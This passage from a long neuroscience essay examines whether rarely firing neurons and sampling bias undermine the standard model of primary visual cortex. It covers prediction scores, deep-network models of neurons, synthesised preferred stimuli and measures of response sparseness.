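A better test is to choose cells without waiting for them to fire. In juxtacellular recording, the experimenter presses a glass pipette against a single neuron and can pass current through the pipette to check that the neuron can spike. *Logarithmically scaled, gamma distributed neuronal spiking* (Levenstein and Okun, 2022) reviews one such dataset from the mouse barrel cortex, which processes touch from the whiskers. Only 14 of the 106 neurons fired less than once in 100 seconds. From these data, Levenstein and Okun estimate that about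 15 per cent of cells in mouse sensory cortex are silent by this definition, about 25 per cent fire between 0.01 and 1 spike a second, and about 25 per cent fire more than 10.

Levenstein and Okun conclude that dark matter is a "non-problem" because most of the missing cells do fire, just at low rates. This is a good answer to the claim that most of the cortex is silent, but a much weaker answer to Olshausen and Field's argument. By the same estimate, about 40 per cent of cells fire less than once a second, not far below the 50 to 60 per cent that Olshausen thought experimenters had missed.

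The mouse data contradict the model behind that number. Levenstein and Okun fitted the firing rates with a gamma distribution, a family of curves that includes the exponential. The fit implies a mean of about 7 spikes a second, including silent cells. An exponential distribution with that mean would put only 13 per cent of cells below 1 spike a second. Real firing rates are more unequal than this, with more cells near zero and a few very active ones that raise the mean. Many cells can therefore be hard to find even where energy is plentiful.

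The same inequality appears in recordings with Neuropixels, silicon probes that carry many recording sites. Researchers insert them without hunting for active cells, which removes much of the old bias toward such cells. In Neuropixels recordings from mouse visual cortex, the slower half of the neurons fired 8.7 per cent of the spikes. It would fire about 15 per cent if firing rates followed an exponential distribution. In the juxtacellular data the slower half fired only 4.1 per cent, so the probes seem to under-represent slow cells too, although the two datasets come from different areas and from mice doing different things. Anatomical counts also suggest that the probes should have picked up about twice as many neurons. Levenstein and Okun think the missing neurons contribute to the background of spikes that software cannot assign to any cell.

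The share of silent cells varies between brain regions. *Sparse activity of identified dentate granule cells during spatial exploration* reports 190 juxtacellular recordings from a layer of the rat hippocampus, made while the animals explored, and 163 of the neurons were silent. Such cells fired readily when injected with current, so they were healthy. We can't infer the exact share in V1 from the whisker area or the hippocampus.

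### What imaging adds, and what it distorts

Calcium imaging also finds cells that are not firing. Researchers give neurons a protein that glows more brightly when calcium enters the cell, as it does after a spike, and watch many neurons at once through a microscope. *Validating silicon polytrodes with paired juxtacellular recordings* contrasts optical studies, which report roughly 50 per cent of neurons as active, with electrical recordings, which find less than 10 per cent.

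In 2020, de Vries and colleagues at the Allen Institute published an imaging survey of nearly 60,000 neurons in the visual cortex of awake mice. They showed the mice gratings, spots, photographs and films, and grouped the cells by which stimuli evoked reliable responses. The largest group responded reliably to none of the stimuli. An electrode search would tend to pass over these cells as unresponsive, and they made up far more of the sample than the 5 to 10 per cent that Olshausen had allowed for.

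Part of the difference could come from the method. Siegle, Ledochowitsch and colleagues (2021), in *Reconciling functional differences in populations of neurons recorded with two-photon imaging*, compared imaging with electrode recordings in the visual cortex of awake mice under closely matched conditions. According to the summary in *Inferring spikes from calcium imaging in dopamine neurons*, electrodes found a larger share of responsive neurons, while imaging found neurons that were more selective between stimuli. Most of these discrepancies disappeared when the researchers restricted the imaging data to highly active cells and sorted the electrode data more strictly. This directly supports the sampling argument, since discarding the quiet cells made one method's results resemble the other's. The result also shows that some apparently responsive "cells" in electrode data may be several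 cells that the software has merged.

The higher selectivity in the imaging data is harder to interpret. Calcium signals are slow and current indicators miss some spikes, so weak responses can go undetected, making a cell look more selective than it is. *A comparison of neuronal population dynamics measured with calcium imaging and electrophysiology* (Wei, Lin and colleagues, 2020) found that the two methods gave different selectivity for single neurons even in matched populations. Imaging therefore provides stronger evidence that quiet cells exist than that they are sharply tuned.

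### Narrow detectors, or something else?

A cell may escape notice because it detects a feature so specific that no experimenter has shown it. If most missed cells were like this, the sampling argument would support Barlow's doctrine. Lennie reasons this way, taking the energy limit as support for Barlow. Olshausen starts from the same low firing rates but writes, in his part of the review by Carandini and colleagues, that we may have to revise our idea of a typical V1 neuron if the missed cells turn out to behave differently from the recorded ones.

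The energy limit cannot settle this, because it restricts how much neurons fire, not what makes them fire. In the earlier invented example, a cell's feature is present in one image in a thousand and drives the cell hard on 90 per cent of those occasions, so strong responses to the feature take up 0.09 per cent of the time. If the cell fires hard 1/63 of the time, Lennie's more probable figure for strongly driven visual cortex, all its strong responses together take up 1.6 per cent of the time. Only about 6 per cent of its strong responses then signal the feature. A cortex can therefore be as quiet as Lennie estimates and still consist of cells that are poor detectors.

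A low average rate is just as ambiguous. A cell that fires at 50 spikes a second to one image in 500, and is otherwise silent, averages 0.1 spikes a second. So does a cell that fires one stray spike every ten seconds whatever is on the screen. Repeating the images distinguishes the two, because only the first cell will respond to the same image each time.

This test works only if the set includes an image with the feature the neuron detects. If one image in 500 has the feature, about 1,500 random images give a 95 per cent chance of including it. If one image in 100,000 has it, the same chance requires 300,000 images, which take about 21 hours to show at four a second. The Allen survey's unreliable cells are therefore unlikely to detect anything common in its stimuli, but they could still detect something rare. They could also respond mainly to other things, such as the animal's movements.

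Changing the animal's state instead of the stimulus gives some evidence against rare features as a general explanation. Levenstein and Okun report that neurons largely keep the same rank by firing rate in sleep and when the animal is awake. A cell's average rate depends mainly on its steady background firing, rather than on how often it enters more active periods. They attribute the differences between cells to how far each cell's voltage usually sits below its firing threshold. The review of spike sorting also mentions cells that are silent in awake animals but fire under anaesthesia, without anyone having found a better stimulus for them.

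However, a cell that sits far below its threshold will also be narrowly tuned, like neuron B in the previous section. A quiet V1 cell might prefer an ordinary oriented edge but respond only when the edge closely matches its preference. Such a cell would fit the feature-detector view well, even though the feature it detects is not exotic.

The most direct way to tell these cases apart is to measure a quiet cell's voltage from inside while the animal sees many stimuli. If ordinary gratings change the voltage in a tuned way but rarely bring it to threshold, the cell is a familiar kind of tuned cell that seldom fires. If the voltage hardly changes whatever the stimulus, the cell may respond to something untested or may have little to do with vision. If many different images change the voltage equally, the cell is not a narrow detector.

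Such recordings have also shown that a quiet cell can start to fire. In *Changing the responses of cortical neurons from sub- to suprathreshold*, researchers recorded from inside neurons in living rats and repeatedly paired single spikes with input from the eyes. When the timing was right, stimuli that had only changed the cell's voltage began to make it fire. Before the pairing, the stimulus that changed the voltage most could still fail to produce spikes, which are the only part of a cell's response that most other neurons receive.

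## How much of V1's natural activity does the standard model explain?

The claim that 85 per cent of V1 is unexplained comes from multiplying two estimates. Olshausen estimates that experimenters have adequately sampled about 40 per cent of V1 cells, and that models can explain 30 to 40 per cent of the variance in those cells' responses. The product is 12 to 16 per cent, which his slides on the chapter draw as a small rectangle inside a square. The rest of the square is the "other 85%".

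The models belong to the standard model of V1, which combines the linear filters, output curves and division by neighbours described earlier. To test such a model, an experimenter shows a film, counts a cell's spikes in each short time window, and compares the counts with the model's predictions. The squared correlation between the two, $\rho^2$, is the share of variance the model explains, so a correlation of 0.5 means 25 per cent.

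### Where the 30 to 40 per cent comes from

Olshausen took this estimate from work in Jack Gallant's laboratory at Berkeley. In 2004, David, Vinje and Gallant made films that imitate what one cell's receptive field receives while an animal looks around a still black-and-white scene. In *Predicting neuronal responses during natural vision* (2005), David and Gallant showed such films to two awake macaques and recorded from 72 V1 neurons. The monkeys kept their eyes still while the picture jumped as if they were looking around. David and Gallant fitted their models to about 90 per cent of each cell's data and tested them on the rest, so a model could not score well by fitting noise.

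They compared two models. The pixel model applies a linear filter to the pixels of roughly the last 200 milliseconds, then a threshold. The Fourier power model first converts each frame into the strength of its stripes at every orientation and width, discarding their position as an ideal complex cell does. On average, the pixel model explained 13 per cent of the variance and the Fourier power model 19 per cent. The Fourier power model was significantly better for 31 cells and the pixel model for 11.

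No model could have reached 100 per cent, because a cell responds differently each time it receives the same film. Averaging over more repeats removes some of this noise, and David and Gallant estimated how the score would rise with the number of repeats, $M$:

$$\frac{1}{\rho^2} = \frac{1}{\rho^2_{\max}} + \frac{A}{M}.$$

The constant $A$ is larger for more variable cells. As $M$ grows, the last term shrinks to zero and the score approaches $\rho^2_{\max}$. For one cell, the Fourier power model explained 10 per cent of the variance in a single run and 14 per cent in the average of ten runs. The formula gave 18 per cent for an unlimited number of runs.

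They then made a similar correction for the limited data used to fit the model, which raised this cell's score to 25 per cent. In the 49 cells with enough data, the scores after both corrections averaged 21 per cent for the pixel model and 40 per cent for the Fourier power model. The 40 per cent is an extrapolation to a model fitted with unlimited data. David and Gallant call it a share of the explainable variance, the part of the variation that the stimulus could in principle predict.

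In the review by Carandini and colleagues, Gallant reports that the models explained about 20 per cent of total variance in the 2004 study and about 40 per cent of explainable variance in the later one. Olshausen writes in the same review that the 2004 models typically explain 30 to 40 per cent of "response variance", without distinguishing total from explainable variance.

The 2004 study also showed that a cell's measured receptive field depends on the stimuli used to measure it. The researchers fitted a separate receptive field to each cell's responses to rapid random gratings, rapid sequences of natural images, and the simulated viewing films. A receptive field fitted with one kind of stimulus predicted responses to that kind better than to the others. The orientations and stripe widths that excited a cell stayed much the same, but those that inhibited it changed with natural images, and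 natural timing altered how the cell responded over time. A preferred orientation measured with gratings may therefore remain accurate in natural viewing even though the rest of the cell's description does not.

### What the multiplication assumes

Let $s$ be the share of cells sampled, $e_s$ the average share of variance explained in those cells, and $e_m$ the same quantity for the missed cells. The average over all of V1 is

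$$E = s\,e_s + (1-s)\,e_m .$$

Olshausen's rectangle sets $e_m = 0$, which treats the standard model as explaining none of the missed cells' activity. That is reasonable as a count of what researchers have demonstrated, but the model might still explain some of the activity of untested cells. If it predicted the missed cells as well as the recorded ones, the sampling problem would not affect the result.

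The share explained also depends on whether cells are counted equally or weighted by their spikes. In the earlier example, where the true mean rate and the detection threshold were both 1 spike a second, the cells that experimenters noticed fired 74 per cent of the spikes, so weighting by spikes about doubles the share explained.

| Assumption | Weight of recorded cells | Variance explained in them | Variance explained in missed cells | Result |
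|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olshausen's estimate | 0.4 | 30–40% | 0 | 12–16% |
| Total variance | 0.4 | 19% | 0 | 8% |
| Missed cells half as predictable | 0.4 | 40% | 20% | 28% |
| Spikes count, not cells | 0.74 | 40% | 0 | 30% |
| Missed cells equally predictable | 0.4 | 40% | 40% | 40% |

The precise figure of 85 per cent does not hold under all of these changes, but even the most favourable row leaves 60 per cent unexplained, so the conclusion that a great deal was missing in 2005 still holds.

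A harder problem is that variance is a poor measure of function. Suppose that changes in contrast cause 80 per cent of the variation in a cell's responses to natural images and changes in orientation cause 10 per cent. A model that ignores orientation could explain up to 90 per cent of the variance, even if later areas use only the cell's information about orientation. Conversely, a model that explains little variance may capture the part of the response that matters. Olshausen and Field's "85% of V1 function" is better understood as 85 per cent of V1's response variance, counted in a particular way.

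### Olshausen and Field's other four problems

Besides biased sampling, Olshausen and Field listed four reasons to distrust the standard model.

Olshausen and Field object that most experiments used **biased stimuli** (spots, gratings or noise), which are ideal for studying linear systems. In a nonlinear system, the responses to these stimuli may not predict the response to their combinations. Nobody can test every combination, so experimenters have to guess which stimuli will reveal the important nonlinearities. Olshausen and Field guess that natural scenes are the most likely to do so.

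They use **biased theories** to mean that researchers and journals prefer a tidy story, and so report where a theory works more often than where it fails. One of their examples is the division of cells into simple and complex, which researchers often make by showing a drifting grating. A simple cell's firing rises and falls as each stripe passes, while a complex cell's firing stays fairly steady. The ratio of the size of this rise and fall to the average firing rate tends to form two clusters, but some studies have suggested that the measure itself creates the clusters and that the cells form a continuum.

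The other example is the edge detector. Olshausen writes that, despite much effort in computer vision, nobody had managed to trace even the simple outline of an object with filters like those of simple or complex cells. He also doubts that an outline is what V1 needs, because animals have to work out how surfaces are arranged in three dimensions, and many edges in an image are only the borders of shadows.

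**Context** is a problem because a V1 cell receives most of its input from other cortical cells. Olshausen cites anatomical work in which less than 5 per cent of the excitatory input to layer 4, the main entry layer of V1, came from the lateral geniculate nucleus. He also cites an estimate that geniculate input accounts for less than 35 per cent of a V1 cell's response. The response also depends on what surrounds the receptive field. When Knierim and Van Essen added a texture of lines around a line in the field, the responses of 122 cells dropped by 34 per cent on average. Vinje and Gallant enlarged natural films from the size of the receptive field to four times its diameter, which increased the information per spike by a factor of 1.85. There are far too many possible surroundings to explore with bars and gratings.

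The last problem, which they call **ecological deviance**, is the models' failure to predict responses to natural stimuli, which David and Gallant measured. Olshausen thinks the way the models fail matters more than the score. In the geniculate nucleus, a linear model predicts nearly every burst of firing but gets its size wrong, and adjusting the model's sensitivity often fixes this. In V1, the models miss some bursts entirely and predict others that don't occur. Olshausen and colleagues saw this in anaesthetised cats when they mapped receptive fields with noise and used them to predict responses to a natural film. The correlation between predicted and actual responses was well below 0.5 for nearly all the cells. But their model used a single filter and didn't divide its output by the activity of neighbouring cells, so it would have failed on complex cells with any film.

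### A less selective recording

In *Testing our conceptual understanding of V1 function*, Köster and Olshausen (2013) later tried to avoid both the biased sampling and the biased stimuli. They placed probes with 32 recording sites through all the layers of visual cortex in anaesthetised cats, showed natural films of 8 to 30 minutes, and kept the 103 cells that fired more than once a second. The cutoff still excluded the cells that fire least, which are the main concern of the sampling argument.

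Köster and Olshausen tested how well each model predicted whether a cell would spike in each 20-millisecond window. The score is the probability that the model ranks a randomly chosen window with a spike above one without, so guessing gives 0.5. A flexible model that can represent many nonlinear responses scored higher than the linear filter on 94 cells, but its score was also close to 0.5 for most cells. The share of cells scoring above 0.6 was 62 per cent in layer 4, 44 per cent in layers 2 and 3, 29 per cent in layer 5, and 8 per cent in layer 6, the deepest. If earlier experimenters recorded mostly from the upper layers, as Köster and Olshausen suspect, they would have overestimated how well the standard model works.

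They also predicted each cell's response to one run of a repeated film from its average response to the other runs. This method requires no theory of the cell, and shows roughly how well any model based on the film alone could do. It usually did better than the receptive field models, so those models failed to capture some real visual responses. But it did not do well for many cells. Some cells fired robustly without responding to the film, and a better model of the visual response would not explain their firing.

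### Simple stimuli or natural ones?

Other contributors to the review were more satisfied with the standard model. David Tolhurst described the responses of ferret simple cells to 500 photographs, each flashed for a tenth of a second. For the cell that a linear model predicted best, the correlation between predicted and actual responses was 0.73, which means the model explained 53 per cent of the variance. The photograph that drove this cell hardest contained a border where the receptive field map predicted one, but with light and dark reversed, because the cell fired when the photograph disappeared. Tolhurst saw little evidence that nonlinear effects could fundamentally change what triggers a simple cell. He added that the failure of an attractively simple model does not mean we have failed to understand the visual cortex as a whole.

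Tolhurst's part of the review reports that a simple cell's receptive field map predicts its best orientation and stripe width well, but predicts the relative size of its responses to other gratings poorly. Adding a threshold after the filter corrects many of these errors. For complex cells, Yang Dan reported models that predicted the preferred orientation to within 3.6 degrees on average. For most of the same cells, however, the models predicted responses to natural images and other complex stimuli much less accurately than noise would allow. A model can therefore find the peak of a cell's tuning curve accurately and still miss much of what the cell does in natural viewing.

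The contributors also disagreed about method. They all wanted models that predict natural responses, but some would use natural scenes only for the final test. They pointed to Hodgkin and Huxley, who held a neuron's voltage at fixed values to work out how it produces a spike, and who would probably not have found their equations by injecting realistic currents. Valerio Mante took this approach with his model of geniculate cells. He estimated nearly all of its parameters with gratings, then tested it on film from a camera on a cat's head and on Disney's *Tarzan*. It predicted the responses better than a linear model with the same number of adjustable parameters. Gallant and Olshausen wanted to use natural scenes to find the model as well as test it, because cells beyond V1 may do things that no grating would reveal.

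Rust and Movshon (2005), in *In praise of artifice*, accept that a theory of vision has to predict responses to natural scenes, but they criticise using photographs and films of such scenes as the stimuli for building the theory. Movshon also argued at the Vision Sciences Society symposium *Artifice versus realism as an experimental methodology* that experimenters can design synthetic stimuli to test particular hypotheses about what the visual system encodes. In a photograph, contrast, orientation and texture all change together, so it is hard to tell which of them changed the response.

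Natural films also make it hard to estimate a cell's sensitivity to some patterns, especially fine ones, because the films contain very little of them. The experimenter in effect divides the measured response by the pattern's strength in the film, and dividing by a number near zero amplifies the noise. David and Gallant therefore had to set the filter to zero for the weakest patterns. Random noise stimuli avoid this problem because they contain all patterns equally.

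*In Praise of Artifice Reloaded*, a later work, gives a different argument for simple stimuli, which is that a few of them can expose errors in a model that natural images don't. It examines a model of vision that performs well on a large database of natural images but fails to reproduce basic trends in masking, in which one pattern makes another harder to see. Changing how the model's filters inhibit one another fixed the masking, and the revised model remained competitive on the database.

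Felsen and Dan (2005), by contrast, argue in *A natural approach to studying vision* that understanding how neural circuits process the stimuli an animal actually meets requires measuring neurons under natural stimulation. Dan's group had found that natural images drove complex cells more effectively than random patterns, even though both kinds of stimuli yielded similar receptive fields.

Neither side's argument rules out using both simple stimuli and natural scenes. The case for building the model from simple stimuli is weaker if the natural scenes contain all the relevant patterns and the experimenter can collect enough responses. In 2005, a laboratory had a few thousand responses per cell, too few to fit a very flexible model.

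### Prediction scores since 2005

Larger datasets and deep networks have improved predictions of how V1 neurons respond to natural images. A convolutional network applies the same small set of filters at every position in an image, then applies further filters to the results. Researchers have fitted such networks to the spikes of V1 neurons in monkeys, and have also reused networks trained to classify objects. Both methods predicted responses better than the earlier models. In *Using deep learning to reveal the neural code for images* (Kindel et al., 2017), predictions for 15 per cent of the V1 neurons came within 10 per cent of the theoretical limit. Some of these neurons responded to textures anywhere in the image instead of to an edge in one place.

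Du, Núñez-Ochoa and colleagues (2024), in *Towards a simplified model of primary visual cortex*, recorded over 29,000 neurons in mouse V1 during up to 65,000 presentations of natural images. They found that two convolutional layers were enough, and that the first needed only 16 filters. The second needed 320 when one network modelled all the neurons together, but a separate "minimodel" fitted to each neuron needed an average of only 32 second-layer filters in mice and 7 in monkeys. These minimodels explained 70 per cent of the neural variance, presumably excluding noise, which no model can predict.

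Replacing the 30 to 40 per cent in Olshausen's calculation with 70 per cent leaves 72 per cent of V1's activity unexplained. But the calculation also assumes that only 40 per cent of V1 cells have been sampled. That figure came from electrode searches, and imaging finds many cells that those searches missed. If the 70 per cent figure applied to every V1 cell, 30 per cent of the activity would be unexplained.

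The scores of 40 and 70 per cent also come from different tests. David and Gallant predicted firing in 14-millisecond windows during a film, and they thought the film's natural timing was the most likely reason for their modest score. Du and colleagues predicted responses to separate still images, which is easier because the model can ignore adaptation from one moment to the next.

Digital twins, which are deep networks fitted to recorded neurons so that researchers can test new stimuli on the model, now handle films as well. In 2025, Eric Wang and colleagues trained one on recordings from the visual cortex of several mice watching natural films. It needed little data to adapt to a new mouse, and it also predicted responses to artificial stimuli that were not in its training films, such as moving dots and noise. This was a step towards Rust and Movshon's goal of a model that works for any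 stimulus.

These networks also go well beyond the standard model. Du and colleagues' minimodels still start with filters and thresholds, so the standard model was partly right about the components. But a cell that combines dozens of filtered signals is not an oriented filter with a few corrections, and the larger models' success does not mean that the standard model explains more of V1's activity.

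### Movement and internal state

A score based on explainable variance leaves out everything that changes from one showing of an image to the next. Suppose the stimulus causes 30 per cent of a cell's variation, the animal's internal state causes 40 per cent, and noise causes the rest. A model that predicts 70 per cent of the explainable variance then predicts 21 per cent of the cell's total variation. Even a nearly perfect model of the visual response would miss most of that variation.

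Olshausen cites work in which the ongoing activity of surrounding cells accounted for 80 per cent of the variance in a single V1 cell's responses. This figure and David and Gallant's 40 per cent are not shares of the same total, because David and Gallant corrected for this kind of variation. Köster and Olshausen observed such variation directly. In some of their sessions, cells' responsiveness to the same 30-second film changed so much within minutes that a receptive field model fitted during a responsive period could be more accurate than the prediction from repeated runs.

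Some of this variation follows the animal's behaviour. In 2019, Stringer and colleagues recorded more than 10,000 neurons in mouse visual cortex while filming the animals' faces. Even without a visual stimulus, the neurons' activity was organised, and part of it tracked what the mouse was doing. This activity continued when the mice saw images, and the visual responses added to it in patterns across the population that were largely separate from those linked to behaviour.

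Spontaneous movements seem to affect V1 less in monkeys than in mice. In 2023, Talluri and colleagues recorded from V1 and neighbouring areas in macaques while filming their faces and bodies. The activity varied with the monkeys' movements, but mostly because the movements changed the image on the retina. Once the researchers accounted for that, spontaneous movements had very little effect. Movement may therefore explain part of the unexplained activity in mouse V1, while in primate V1 that activity needs another explanation, such as changes in arousal or attention, or signals from other cortical cells.

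### Does a model that predicts responses explain function?

Carandini and colleagues hold that the final test of whether we know what the visual system does is whether we can predict how its neurons will respond to any image or film. They want a compact description of what each neuron computes, which they consider necessary for linking neural activity to perception. On this view, a model that predicts 70 per cent of the explainable variance is most of the way to an explanation.

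This use of "what it does" covers only the step from image to spikes. If two V1 cells responded identically to every image, one perfect model would fit both. But they could contribute to quite different behaviour if one sent its spikes to a higher visual area and the other to a centre that controls eye movements, and no prediction score would reflect that difference in function.

Predictive models can still narrow down the possible functions. Du and colleagues tested whether their networks' outputs could be used to recognise textures and objects, and found that a small first layer followed by a large second one worked well. They also traced how a model neuron comes to respond similarly to different pictures of the same texture. Most of this tolerance appeared at the last step, where the model pools its filtered signals over an area, rather than building up gradually. These results show what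 information V1 could supply and how a V1-like circuit could produce it, but not whether later areas use V1's spikes to recognise textures.

Olshausen wants a theory of how the cortex solves the problems of vision. In *What I think the other 85% is doing*, he proposes that the cortex infers the state of the world from ambiguous images. By Bayes' rule, the probability of a scene given the image is proportional to how probable the image would be given that scene, multiplied by how likely the scene was beforehand. V1 cells would then interact with higher areas to determine which surfaces and objects are present, and their responses would depend on the interpretation as well as the pattern of light. A flexible network might predict such responses well by learning which images lead to which interpretations. Neither the network's high score nor a list of the edges V1 cells prefer would show that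 V1 is doing inference.

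## How do neurons respond to natural images, most of which are far from the preferred stimulus?

Researchers can also use a digital twin to search for a neuron's preferred stimulus, then show it to the animal. In 2019, one group did this in mouse V1 and another in monkey V4. A third ran a comparable search directly on neurons in monkey IT. Their results are the strongest evidence in favour of preferred stimuli.

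### Images made for single neurons

In *Inception loops discover what excites neurons most using deep predictive models* (2019), Walker, Sinz and their colleagues imaged over 2,000 V1 neurons in each of five awake mice. On the first day, they showed each mouse 5,000 photographs and recorded the neurons' responses. They trained a convolutional network to predict these responses, then chose 150 neurons per mouse that responded reliably and that the network predicted reasonably well. For each of these neurons, they used activation maximization on the network to synthesise an image with the highest predicted response they could reach, which they called the neuron's most exciting input. Over the following days, they found the same neurons again and recorded their responses while showing the mice these images.

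The textbook preferred stimulus for a V1 cell is a Gabor patch, a few stripes that fade out at the edges. Many of the most exciting inputs looked quite different, with sharp corners, checkerboards and curved strokes. To check whether these details mattered, Walker and Sinz compared each neuron's response to its most exciting input with its responses to several other images. These included the neuron's linear receptive field (the best image according to a model with a single filter), the best Gabor patch for the digital twin, and the best of 5,000 new photographs after cropping to the size and position of the most exciting input.

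| Rival image | Neurons tested | Most exciting input stronger | Significantly stronger | Rival significantly stronger |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear receptive field | 750 | 569 | 228 | 10 |
| Best Gabor patch | 150 | 131 | 93 | 2 |
| Best photograph, cropped | 150 | 114 | 52 | 11 |
| Same photograph, uncropped | 150 | 102 | 62 | 11 |

The most exciting inputs clearly drove the neurons harder than the Gabor patches did. Their advantage over the cropped photographs was smaller, and it was not significant for 87 of the 150 neurons. The most effective photographs also closely resembled the synthetic images, so these mouse neurons seem to respond to features common in natural scenes.

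Walker and Sinz also used the most exciting input and the linear receptive field as linear filters to predict the neuron's responses to other images. The linear receptive field predicted them better, even though it drove the neuron less.

Pouya Bashivan, Kohitij Kar and James DiCarlo ran the V4 experiment at MIT. Neuroscience News' *Artificial neural networks can be used to drive brain activity* describes the kind of network they used, which learns from more than a million photographs labelled with their main object. According to the news report *Such tailored regulation of neural activity*, they tested the synthetic images at 59 recording sites in three macaques. At 40 of the sites, the synthetic images evoked more firing than any photograph of a real object, generally by 39 per cent. They also evoked more firing than patterns that earlier researchers had designed to drive such neurons.

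Ponce, Xiao and colleagues (2019), in *Evolving Images for Visual Neurons Using a Deep Generative Network*, searched for images that evoke strong firing without using a model of the neuron. They used a network that turns a list of 4,096 numbers into a picture. Each search began with 40 random textures, which they showed to a macaque for a tenth of a second each while recording from IT. They kept the lists for the ten images that evoked the most firing, made 30 new ones by recombining and randomly altering the lists, and repeated this for up to 250 rounds. The synthetic images became more effective in 45 of 46 experiments. The best synthetic image and the best reference image evoked significantly different responses in 25 experiments, and the synthetic image evoked the stronger response in 24 of those. The reference images came from a set of 108 in some experiments and 2,550 in others, so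 a larger collection might have contained more effective images.

Ponce and colleagues then tested whether the evolved image predicts responses to new photographs. They used the activations of an object-recognition network to rank photographs by their similarity to the evolved image, then showed the monkey the ten closest, ten from the middle and the ten farthest. The closest photographs evoked the strongest responses and the farthest the weakest. The typical drop from one group to the next ranged from 6 to 21 spikes a second, depending on the monkey. The preferred stimulus therefore helps predict the neuron's responses to other images.

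In the same measurements, most photographs are nearly at right angles to the preferred stimulus, as random pixel patterns are, even though the space reflects the content of pictures. For one neuron, the closest 100 of 100,300 photographs had an average correlation of 0.38 with the evolved image, or an angle of about 68 degrees. The middle 100 had an average correlation of 0.06, or about 87 degrees.

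Ponce and colleagues suggest that the evolved images may lie beyond anything the animal would normally see, as Berkes and Wiskott had warned. The 39 per cent excess in V4 is consistent with this. It is also unclear whether each neuron has only one optimum. Repeated searches on the same IT neuron produced similar but not identical images. *Neuronal tuning aligns dynamically with object and texture manifolds* (2026) gives the example of a neuron that might respond strongly to pictures of a centipede, a truck and a bridge. It would be hard to predict the other two from any one of these pictures.

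### How often does a natural image come close to the peak?

Walker and Sinz estimated with their model neurons that, on average, 1.6 per cent of cropped photographs evoke more than half the response to the most exciting input, and 0.04 per cent evoke more than three quarters. Out of 5,000 photographs, that would be 80 above half and 2 above three quarters.

Neuroscientists would call such a neuron sparse, but they measure sparseness in several ways. Lifetime sparseness describes how far a neuron's strong responses are confined to a small share of the stimuli it meets. For responses $r_1, \dots, r_n$ to $n$ images, a common measure is

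$$S = \frac{1 - \left(\sum r_i/n\right)^2 \big/ \left(\sum r_i^2/n\right)}{1 - 1/n}.$$

$S$ is 0 if the neuron responds equally to every image and 100 per cent if it responds to only one. If it responds equally to a fraction $f$ of a large set of images and not at all to the others, $S$ is about $1 - f$. Another measure is skewness, the average of $\left((r_i - \bar r)/\sigma\right)^3$, where $\bar r$ is the mean response and $\sigma$ the standard deviation. Skewness is zero if the responses are spread evenly above and below the mean, and large if a few are far above it. Researchers also count the images that evoke at least half the maximum response.

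These measures can disagree, as four invented neurons show. Each sees 5,000 images.

| Distribution of responses | $S$ | Skewness | Images above half the maximum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 50% | 2 | 1% |
| Exponential, plus a constant baseline equal to its mean | 20% | 2 | 2% |
| Equal response to 15% of images, none to the rest | 85% | 2 | 15% |
| Normal, with a mean three times its standard deviation | 10% | 0 | 37% |

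The top three neurons are equally sparse by skewness. The one that responds equally to 15 per cent of images is the sparsest by $S$, but the least sparse of those three by the half-maximum count. The baseline reduces $S$ by more than half and leaves skewness unchanged. The half-maximum count also depends on how many images the experimenter shows, because a larger set usually produces a higher maximum response. With 1.2 million images, the share for the exponential neuron would fall from 1 per cent to less than 0.1 per cent.

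Walker and Sinz's 1.6 per cent is therefore weaker evidence for feature detectors than it seems. The exponential neuron comes close to the same figure, yet it responds at least slightly to nearly every image. Its strongest 1 per cent of responses contain only about 6 per cent of its spikes, so later stages receive about 94 per cent of its spikes from images that evoke less than half its maximum response. Real neurons can behave similarly. Karantzas and colleagues cite a 1997 study that found roughly exponential distributions of spike counts in both V1 and IT.

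Some recordings suggest greater selectivity. *Large-scale two-photon imaging revealed super-sparse population codes in the V1 superficial layer* (2018) reports that a given natural image drove only about 0.5 per cent of the imaged neurons in awake macaques above half their maximum response. This is population sparseness, the share of neurons that respond to one image. If measured over the same neurons and images, its average equals the average share of images that drive one neuron above half its maximum, because both averages equal the share of all neuron-image pairs above that threshold. But calcium imaging can exaggerate how selective neurons are.

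In IT, Lehky, Kiani and colleagues (2011) found that single neurons had few responses that were extremely strong relative to their ordinary ones. They infer that each neuron responds to a feature simple enough to appear often, even in a limited set of images. The responses of the whole population to an image included more extreme values, which they attribute to different neurons responding to many different features. A population can therefore respond sparsely to an image even though its individual neurons are not very selective.

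### What the rest of the scene does to a response

Photographs cropped to the receptive field leave out the surroundings present in ordinary viewing. To find out what those surroundings contribute, Vinje and Gallant recorded from 61 V1 neurons in two awake macaques (*Sparse Coding and Decorrelation in Primary Visual Cortex During Natural Vision*, 2000). They showed films of simulated viewing, like those David and Gallant later used. The patch of scene in the film was one, two, three or four times as wide as the receptive field, with the same centre at every size.

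As the patch grew, average sparseness ($S$) rose from 41 to 52, 61 and then 62 per cent. In one neuron it rose from 16 to 53 per cent. Across 36 neurons, the image around the receptive field significantly changed the response in 29 per cent of film frames, suppressing it about 4.5 times as often as raising it. A preferred stimulus that covers only the receptive field does not predict these changes.

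Vinje and Gallant conclude that V1 uses a sparse code, but a sparseness of 62 per cent is not far above the 50 per cent that an exponential distribution of responses would give. A neuron that fired equally in 38 per cent of frames and stayed silent in the rest would also score 62 per cent. Part of the score comes from timing, because V1 neurons often fire a burst when the eyes land on a new spot and then quieten. When Vinje and Gallant averaged the responses over each simulated fixation, sparseness rose from 23 to only 45 per cent. These lower figures better reflect how selectively the neurons respond to different parts of a scene.

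They also checked whether the edge of the small patch had distorted the comparison. Adding a white ring to the largest film, at the border of the receptive field, raised sparseness by 8 per cent in 12 neurons. The edge of the small patch may therefore have raised sparseness too, and the surroundings may have a larger effect than the one measured. In another 11 neurons, sparseness was slightly higher when the monkeys looked around freely than during films that recreated the same views, and the two measures correlated at 0.91.

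The surroundings also made V1 neurons' responses less alike. Vinje and Gallant treated each neuron's responses to a film as a list of numbers and measured the angle between two neurons' lists, which is small if the neurons respond at the same moments. The average angle grew from 51 degrees with the smallest patch to 67 degrees with the largest. This fits the increase in information per spike that they reported in 2002, described earlier.

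It is less clear whether the surroundings have to be natural. In 22 neurons, Vinje and Gallant found no significant difference in sparseness between natural films and rapid sequences of gratings. *Experience-Dependent Specialization of Receptive Field Surround for Selective Coding of Natural Scenes* (2014) reports a closer comparison in 21 V1 neurons of mature mice. The researchers surrounded a natural film with either more of the same film or a scrambled version that kept its contrast and its mix of coarse and fine patterns. Both surroundings reduced firing, but the natural one made the neurons more selective. The stripes in both gratings and natural scenes may account for much of the effect, and larger structures such as long contours may add to it.

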